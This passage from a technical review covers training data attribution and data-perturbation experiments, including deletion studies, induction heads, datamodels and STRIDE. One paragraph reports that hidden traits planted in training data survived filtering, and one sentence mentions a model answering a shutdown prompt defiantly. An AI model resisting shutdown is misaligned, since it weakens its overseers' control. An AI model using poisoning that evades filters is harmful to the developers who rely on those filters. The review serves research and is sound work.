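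In a further study, published in *Nature Communications* in August 2026, Dai and Gifford found that an output often stays the same whichever training image is left out. This becomes more common as the training data grow, and according to the newsletter Ninzaverse, Dai and Gifford call it "attribution decay". As MIT's *When AI art has no author* explains, it makes little sense to attribute such an output to any single image.

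Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources* points out that the result comes from a test that removes a single photograph. Some coverage presented it more broadly, as a discovery that AI models forget where their material came from. The test doesn't show that a photographer's whole archive has no effect. Removing 5,000 pictures in one style might change the output a great deal even if removing any one of them changes nothing. The archive may therefore be a better unit of attribution than the picture for someone seeking payment.

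A trait can also be spread so thinly that no example appears to carry it. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, planted hidden traits in otherwise harmless training data. The traits survived filtering, even when the filterer knew exactly how they had been planted, and they survived having another model paraphrase every example. Deleting a few top-ranked examples is unlikely to remove such a trait.

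### Do the methods agree with one another?

When retraining takes too much computation, checking whether different methods agree might be a reasonable substitute. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models with up to eight billion parameters. The methods belonged to four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activations, embeddings from a separate model, and shared words.

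Rankings agreed moderately within a family and very little between families. The correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within families. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for word overlap and embeddings.

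Plain gradient similarity and an influence function with a curvature correction had almost no average rank correlation, yet each was good at predicting which of two documents the other would rank higher. Reversed rankings are a likelier explanation than Schoenegger and Roth's, which is that the methods agree on the relative importance of individual documents but not on the ranking as a whole. The prediction test fits a new weight for every query, and that weight can be negative, so an exactly reversed ranking counts as perfect agreement. With only one score to predict from, 75% accuracy requires a Kendall rank correlation of about 0.5 or −0.5. An average near zero therefore suggests that the two methods agree for some queries and give nearly opposite rankings for others. Such reversals would be a serious disagreement, because they turn proponents into opponents.

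Anders and colleagues compared influence scores with BM25 more closely. For OLMo2-1B, the overlap between the two top-100 lists fell from 11% to 1% when they left out the curvature correction. The overlap also varied by query, from almost complete to none.

Influence scores could usually tell BM25's top 100 documents from random ones, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. BM25 scored only 0.63 at recognising the most influential documents. Anders and colleagues recommend using text search to choose candidates and then ranking those by influence, because this saves so much computation. Computing influence scores for 100,000 documents took about an hour per query on 16 graphics processors. However, BM25's low score suggests that the text search would leave out many influential documents before the ranking began.

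Two methods that agree could still share the same error. But the disagreement between methods matters in disputes over credit or blame, because the choice of method can decide the outcome. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim, even after other methods have failed to.

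## Can deliberate changes to the training data explain what a model represents?

When attribution methods disagree about which documents mattered, researchers can sometimes settle the question with an experiment. In controlled data perturbation, they compare models trained with and without a chosen property of the data. They can measure how the change in the data affected both the models' answers and their representations, the patterns of internal activations with which a model encodes an input or a concept.

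### Building the datasets

The versions of the corpus should differ in only one property. Common choices are the frequency of a word or fact, whether two names occur together, the order of the documents, and the diversity of contexts for a word or fact. To study diversity, one version might describe an invented town in 1,000 different sentences while the other repeats ten of those sentences 100 times each, so that both mention the town equally often.

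When we remove a property from the training data, everything else should stay the same, including the model's size, the number of training steps and the total amount of text. But this is hard, because if we delete 5% of a corpus, the second model trains on less text, and if we fill the gap by repeating other documents, those documents count for more in training. The usual remedy is to train a control model. We delete the same amount of randomly chosen text from its corpus and fill the gap in the same way, so it has the same side effects but its training data still contains the property.

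We learn more from testing several doses than from comparing two versions of the training data. If we train models on 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 mentions of the town and the effect rises steadily, chance is an unlikely explanation. The series also shows whether the effect appears only above a minimum dose. Each dose needs several training runs to average out the noise from random seeds.

### Is the gap larger than the seed noise?

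Suppose we train five models on a varied corpus and five on a repetitive one. For each model, we fit a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to predict a property of the text, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. The probes' average accuracy is 0.82 for the varied corpus and 0.61 for the repetitive one. The table shows two invented sets of results with these averages.

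| | Varied corpus, five seeds | Repetitive corpus, five seeds | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable training | 0.80, 0.81, 0.82, 0.83, 0.84 | 0.58, 0.60, 0.61, 0.62, 0.64 | 0.18 to 0.24 |
| Noisy training | 0.62, 0.74, 0.84, 0.93, 0.97 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.52, 0.66, 0.87 | −0.01 to 0.43 |

The interval extends 2.31 standard errors on either side of the gap, which is the usual factor for two groups of five. The standard error is $\sqrt{s_A^2/5+s_B^2/5}$, where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations across seeds. The gap of 0.21 is about 17 standard errors in the stable case but only about 2.2 in the noisy case. Because 2.2 is less than 2.31, the noisy interval includes zero, and the data are compatible with no difference.

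The sample size that matters here is the number of trained models, so a large test set doesn't solve this problem. With 10,000 test sentences, each model's score is accurate to within about 0.01, and a comparison of one model from each corpus would look decisive. But in the noisy case the result could be backwards, with 0.62 for the varied corpus and 0.87 for the repetitive one.

What a probe's accuracy shows also depends on the baseline. If 60% of the test sentences have singular subjects, a classifier that always answers "singular" scores 0.60, so a probe score of 0.61 is almost no evidence that the model represents subject number.

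### Comparing models whose neurons don't line up

We can't compare two networks neuron by neuron. Swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves a network's output unchanged, so nothing in training fixes where a piece of information ends up. One run may encode plural subjects in neuron 7, and the next may spread the same information over fifty neurons.

Probes avoid this problem because we fit a new one for each model. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the model may never use it. A probe can also fail when the information is present. For example, if a model marks plural subjects by activating exactly one of two neurons, and singular subjects by activating both or neither, no linear classifier can separate the two cases. A more powerful probe could, but it might also learn to compute whether the subject is plural from cruder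 information, even if the model doesn't.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares whole representations. We run both models on the same $n$ inputs and subtract each neuron's average activation. For each model we then build an $n$ by $n$ table of the inner products between the activations for every pair of inputs. With $K$ and $L$ for the two tables,

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

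The result is 1 if the inputs have the same relative similarities to each other in both models. Shuffling or rotating the neurons does not change the result.

CKA can miss an important change because directions with large variance dominate the tables it compares. Suppose a model encodes sentence length with a variance of 100 and, independently, plural subjects with a variance of 1. A second model encodes length the same way but has unrelated noise of variance 1 in place of the plural feature. The CKA between them is 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999, although a probe for plural subjects would fall from perfect accuracy to chance. A low CKA doesn't identify what changed, and it can be interpreted only by comparing it with the CKA between models trained on the same data with different seeds.

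The most specific way to compare the models is to look for a known circuit in each. The experimenter measures whether any group of components performs the circuit's function, then switches that group off to see whether the model's answers get worse. This test can find only mechanisms that someone has already described. The experimenter may also wrongly conclude that the second model has lost the function when a different part of that model performs it.

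### Removing a construction from the corpus

Most of the published experiments measure a model's behaviour without examining its internals. One of the most thorough, *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024), studies phrases such as "a beautiful five days", where "a" comes before a plural noun. Misra and Mahowald trained small transformers on a corpus of 100 million words, in which only 2,448 of 11.5 million utterances contain such a phrase. To pass a test item, a model had to rate the correct phrase above four corrupted versions, including "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days", which it would do 6.25% of the time by guessing.

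Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the items, and those trained without any detected examples still passed 47%, averaged over three seeds. Models that only count sequences of two or four words scored 0%, so short word patterns can't explain the result.

The filter could have missed some examples, though a hand check suggested that it caught 17 of 18. To test whether a few missed examples would matter, Misra and Mahowald added 300 scrambled phrases to the data and checked whether the models learned that order. The results hardly changed. In another comparison, they replaced every correct phrase with an order like "five beautiful a days". Although these models had seen only the scrambled order, they passed about 43% of the items for the correct order and 37% for the scrambled one.

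Something else in the corpus must therefore support the construction. Misra and Mahowald removed several candidates, one at a time, from the corpus that already lacked the phrases. After each removal, they repeated other utterances to bring the corpus back to its previous size.

| Also removed | Utterances | Effect on the unseen phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases like "the beautiful five days" | 15,781 | almost none |
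| Phrases like "a few days" | 55,373 | much less likely |
| The above, and sentences like "five miles is a long way" | 62,744 | much less likely |
| Enough text to make numerals as common as adjectives after "a" | 571,874 | much less likely |
| Random utterances | 571,874 | small |

Removing the phrases that look most similar, with "the" in place of "a", made almost no difference, but removing sentences that treat several days or miles as a single unit made the unseen phrases 36.5% less likely on average. These removals had much less effect when the corpus still contained those phrases.

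Misra and Mahowald also split the 2,448 examples into halves with more and less varied wording and trained models on each. Varied adjectives and nouns helped the models accept new phrases, but varied numerals did not.

The random control rules out the loss of text as an explanation, but not other properties that the removed utterances share. This is a particular concern for the filter that balances adjectives and numerals, which removed 5% of the corpus.

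Patil and colleagues applied the same idea more widely in 2024, removing the direct examples of 15 points of grammar from a Wikipedia corpus. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, which reuses their filters, the effects were mostly modest. Removing the examples of one rule also didn't hurt performance on related rules more than on unrelated ones. One possible reason is that direct examples made up a median of only 5.7% of the 60,000 sentences with the highest influence scores for a rule.

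Deleting the influential indirect sentences did reveal relationships between rules. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.2 points on other rules in the same category (two kinds of subject-verb agreement, for example, belong to one category) and by 0.4 points on rules in other categories. Related rules also shared twice as many influential sentences as unrelated rules. This is indirect evidence that the models encode related rules together, which a test of the models' activations could check.

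The deletions also showed that some abilities were weaker than they looked. The models were right 82% of the time on a rule involving the word "only". Deleting the influential sentences, which made up 2.5% of the corpus, lowered their accuracy by 42 points more than deleting matched random sentences did.

### Inserting invented words

Filtering never fully controls how often a model sees a word, because real words turn up everywhere. With invented words, the experimenter decides exactly how often they occur. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (Oba, Oseki and colleagues, 2024) added sentences with invented words to 16 million words of Wikipedia and trained a small model on the result. Each sentence appeared 0, 1, 5, 25, 50, 75 or 100 times. The table uses "wug" for the invented word. The paper tested whether the model preferred "wug has devoted herself"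 to "wug has devoted himself", and ran similar tests for six other points of grammar.

| Sentence added to the training data | Result over the seven points |
|---|---|
| The test sentence itself: "wug has devoted herself" | accuracy generally rose with the dose |
| Same structure, other words: "wug is painting herself" | accuracy rose, more slowly, for four points |
| Other structure: "wug judges her work" | accuracy mostly didn't rise |

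In one case, more evidence about a verb made the model worse at handling it. Sentences such as "every lion hunts what no prey can wug" show that "wug" takes an object, here "what". But the more of these sentences the model was trained on, the lower it scored "some trees wugged the car". Oba and colleagues think it learned a cruder rule from the word order, since "wug" always came last in those sentences.

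The difference in tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with Misra and Mahowald's. Their models, trained on 100 million words, had to accept a new arrangement of familiar words. Oba and colleagues' model, trained on a sixth as much text, had to learn the properties of a new word from at most 100 sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues raise another possibility, that word associations left over after filtering keep accuracy modestly above chance and are mistaken for real generalisation. The word-counting models scored zero on "a beautiful five days", which is evidence against this explanation for that construction.

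Small design choices also have large effects in insertion studies. Oba and colleagues originally made each invented word a single new vocabulary item, with nothing in its form to mark it as plural. Before being trained on any of these words, the models scored between 47% and 62% on three points of grammar. When Oba and colleagues instead built the invented words from ordinary word pieces, with normal plural endings, the scores before training on them were between 81% and 91%.

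### Removing a fact

Facts seem easier to remove from training data than rules, because one can search for the names involved. Elazar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, used causal inference without retraining any models. Sindlinger and colleagues describe that work as establishing a causal link between models' factual answers and how often names occur, alone or together, in the training data. In 2026, Nadkarni and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues retrained models after removing names or replacing them with anonymous ones, and both groups found that this suppressed the learning of facts. Replacing a name alters the corpus less than removing it, since the rest of the sentence stays.

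But deleting sentences that contain both names isn't enough to keep a model from learning a fact. Nadkarni and colleagues found that such co-occurrences don't fully explain which facts a model learns, and *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports the same for Persian text. With those sentences deleted, the model still got many of the facts right in Persian, perhaps because the two names also appear in neighbouring sentences of the same document. Deleting every sentence that mentions the subject lowered accuracy further, while deleting a similar amount of random text barely changed it.

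The stricter filter removes everything else in the corpus about the subject. If a model trained on the filtered corpus can't give Marie Curie's birthplace, the reason could be that the fact was missing or that the model has hardly any representation of her. A partial filter can also distort the result. The Persian study suggests that repeated mentions of a name in neutral sentences may give the model a shallow, Persian-only representation of it, which weakens what the model had learned from English.

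Better annotation would make these filters more precise. *LMEnt* (2025) adds 7.3 million labels to English Wikipedia, each linking a mention to a specific person, place or thing. The labels cover pronouns and other indirect references that a search for the name would miss. *LMEnt* also includes 12 trained models and a record of which entities appeared in each training step.

A model can still guess some facts even if a filter removes every mention of them from its training data. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Christoph and colleagues, in which models recalled facts even though the researchers never found the two names in each fact together in the training data. They attribute this to some answers being likely in general and to transfer from related facts.

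### From properties of the data to circuits inside the model

Experiments on internal structure have mostly studied in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a pattern from its prompt without changing its parameters. In 2022 Stephanie Chan and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of labelled handwritten characters and varied how the characters were distributed. In-context learning appeared when the same characters came in bursts and when there were many rare ones, as with words in natural text. With few characters and no bursts, the models memorised the labels instead.

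Researchers later investigated which circuits are responsible. The best-known candidate is the induction head. Attention heads read information from earlier tokens, and an induction head is one that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "Zorald Pfaff" and later "Zorald" again, the head finds the first "Zorald", reads the token after it and makes "Pfaff" more likely. According to *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026), earlier studies of how induction heads form either used simplified synthetic data or observed correlations in natural text. The paper's own method intervenes on natural text.

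The method combines influence functions with retraining. In place of the loss on a query, the measurement $f$ is the strength of one attention head. For an induction head, Chen and colleagues feed the model random sequences that repeat and measure how much the head adds to the score of the correct next token. They then compute the influence formula using only that head's parameters $\theta_h$:

$$s(z)=-\nabla_{\theta_h}f^\top\,\hat H_h^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_h}\ell(z)$$

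Here $\hat H_h$ is the EK-FAC approximation to the curvature for those parameters. The score is the effect of adding weight to $z$, so a positive value means the example strengthens the head.

Chen and colleagues applied this to four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They scored every training sample from the period in which the head forms, about a million per model. Then they repeated that part of the training, either skipping the top-ranked samples (at most 10% of the total) or adding extra copies of them. The head formed later when they skipped these samples and sooner when they added copies. Skipping or copying random samples had almost no effect. A stricter control, using samples matched for repeated word sequences and type of text, also had less effect than the top-ranked samples.

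Many of the top-ranked samples looked like junk, including XML files, LaTeX source, database rows and repeated meaningless strings. This makes sense for a component that continues repetitions, but a developer cleaning a corpus would probably delete some of these samples.

The samples changed when the head formed, but models trained with and without them ended up with heads of similar strength. The head kept developing even when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the samples in the window. An influence ranking that lists a few thousand samples as the causes of the head would therefore be misleading, because nearly any large body of text would eventually have produced such a head.

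The experiment also gives evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. Models became better at using a long context to predict later words when interventions strengthened the heads, and worse when interventions weakened them. Chen and colleagues present this as causal evidence but acknowledge that there may be hidden confounders. For example, repetitive text could also improve the use of context through other components, and changing the data can't separate that effect from the effect of the heads. Experiments that switch the heads off in a trained model are better suited to that question, and Chen and colleagues cite one from 2025 in which doing so impaired learning from examples in the prompt.

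Studying a single head can also be misleading. In the 14-million-parameter model, the same heads performed the same functions throughout. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads weakened sharply after an intervention while others grew stronger, as if the function had moved between them. A researcher who tracked only one of the weakened heads would have concluded that the change in the data had damaged the mechanism.

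### Changing many random subsets

All of these experiments need someone to guess the relevant property first. Datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, replace the guess with many random changes. The researcher trains models on random subsets of the data, records the measurement for each, and fits a weight $w_i$ for every training example so that

$$m(S)\approx b+\sum_{z_i\in S}w_i$$

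where $b$ is a constant. The weights serve as attribution scores, and they come from real retraining instead of derivatives.

They still assume that effects add up. In the earlier example with A, its copy A′ and a different example B, the utility is 0.6 with A, A′ or both but not B, 0.2 with B alone, and 0.9 with B and at least one of A and A′. An ordinary least-squares fit to all eight subsets gives a constant of 0.125 and weights of 0.325 for A, 0.325 for A′ and 0.275 for B. These weights equal the Data Banzhaf values because both methods give every subset equal weight.

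| Subset | True utility | Datamodel's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A and A′ | 0.6 | 0.775 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.725 |
| A, A′ and B | 0.9 | 1.05 |

The datamodel gives the two copies a higher score than the better pair. Random subsets contain evidence that the copies are redundant, but a plain sum can't represent this. Adding a weight for every pair would fix this example but require half a trillion weights for a million documents.

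Even the plain sum has far more unknown weights than the number of models anyone could train. Estimating them becomes feasible if we assume that only a few examples matter for a given query. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 documents matters. Ten subsets are enough to find it if each document belongs to a different combination of them, because only that document's combination will affect the query. With $k$ influential documents among $n$, the number of subsets needed grows roughly as $k\log(n/k)$. For 50 documents among 11.4 million, that is about 617, ignoring a constant factor.

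*STRIDE* uses this idea and also avoids training the subset models. It keeps one finished model fixed and learns a small correction, called a steering operator, for each subset. The operator takes the model's activations and shifts its predictions for the next token. Training the operators involves three goals:

- The operator for a subset should improve predictions on the documents in that subset.
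- It should leave predictions on other documents alone.
- The effects of all the operators should be close to a sum of contributions from single documents.

For a new query, STRIDE applies every operator, records how much each changes the loss, and searches for a small set of documents that explains the pattern. For 500 queries on the largest of four pretrained models (1.38 billion parameters), this took 9.9 hours on a single H100. STRIDE had the highest linear datamodelling score (LDS) of the methods tested at every model size, between 0.16 and 0.18, compared with 0.11 to 0.13 for LoGra. Of the four fine-tuning datasets, STRIDE did best on two, and AirRep, a method based on learned text embeddings, did best on the other two.

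An LDS of 0.17 is still low, and the scores have a weaker causal basis than those of a real datamodel because the operators learn only from the text of each subset, not from a model retrained on it. The third goal also builds in the additivity that the LDS assumes. STRIDE attributes a typical query to about 55 documents because its final step favours short lists, whereas Grosse and colleagues found influence spread over tens of thousands of passages.

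Training the finished models for one more step on the documents STRIDE ranked highest had almost the same effect as training them on random documents, and for two of the four models the sign of the difference depended on how many documents were used. In one example, OLMo-2-7B responded defiantly to a prompt about being shut down, and the top-ranked document was advice to federal contractors about a government shutdown. STRIDE was more useful alongside another method. In a test with maths problems deliberately leaked into the training data, LoGra alone flagged 62% of the leaked copies, and LoGra and STRIDE together flagged 74%.

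### Do small models predict large ones?

Retraining is practical mainly for small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* retrained 270 models with 67 million parameters each, using about 5,700 hours of GPU time, to test one deletion size. How useful such experiments are to people building large models depends on whether the effects also occur in those models.

There is some evidence that training data affect small and large models in similar ways. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* defends its use of small models by citing a 2025 finding by Khaddaj and colleagues that the effects tend to be correlated. Chen and colleagues tested this for induction heads. They took the 2,000 top-ranked samples for the smallest Pythia model, had a language model describe the samples' patterns and write programs to generate similar text, and added that text to the training data of all four models.

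| Parameters | Head strength, normal training | With added text |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31 million | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70 million | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160 million | 0.508 | 0.558 |

Text based on the smallest model helped the largest one more than text based on the largest model's own top-ranked samples, which raised the strength only to 0.521. But this is a favourable case, because the copying mechanism is simple and appears in all four models. Chen and colleagues also computed scores for OLMo-2 models with one and seven billion parameters and found recognisable language patterns in the top samples, but they didn't retrain those models.

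Abilities that appear only with more training are less predictable. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments, removing sentences with reflexive pronouns slightly raised accuracy for models trained on 68 million tokens, lowered it by 2.7 points at 130 million tokens, and lowered it to chance with the largest training set.

The smallest models had barely learned the rule, so there was little ability for the filter to remove. That experiment alone would have suggested that these sentences were useless or slightly harmful, though they later turned out to account for the whole ability. Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential passages become more abstract as models grow, which also suggests that the influence of training data depends on model size.

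A small model is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a larger one once it can do the task. Before that, its response to a change in the data is mostly noise. Testing the same change at two or three small model sizes takes little compute and helps check whether the effect depends on scale. An effect that shrinks or reverses between 70 and 160 million parameters is a poor basis for predictions about a model with 70 billion.
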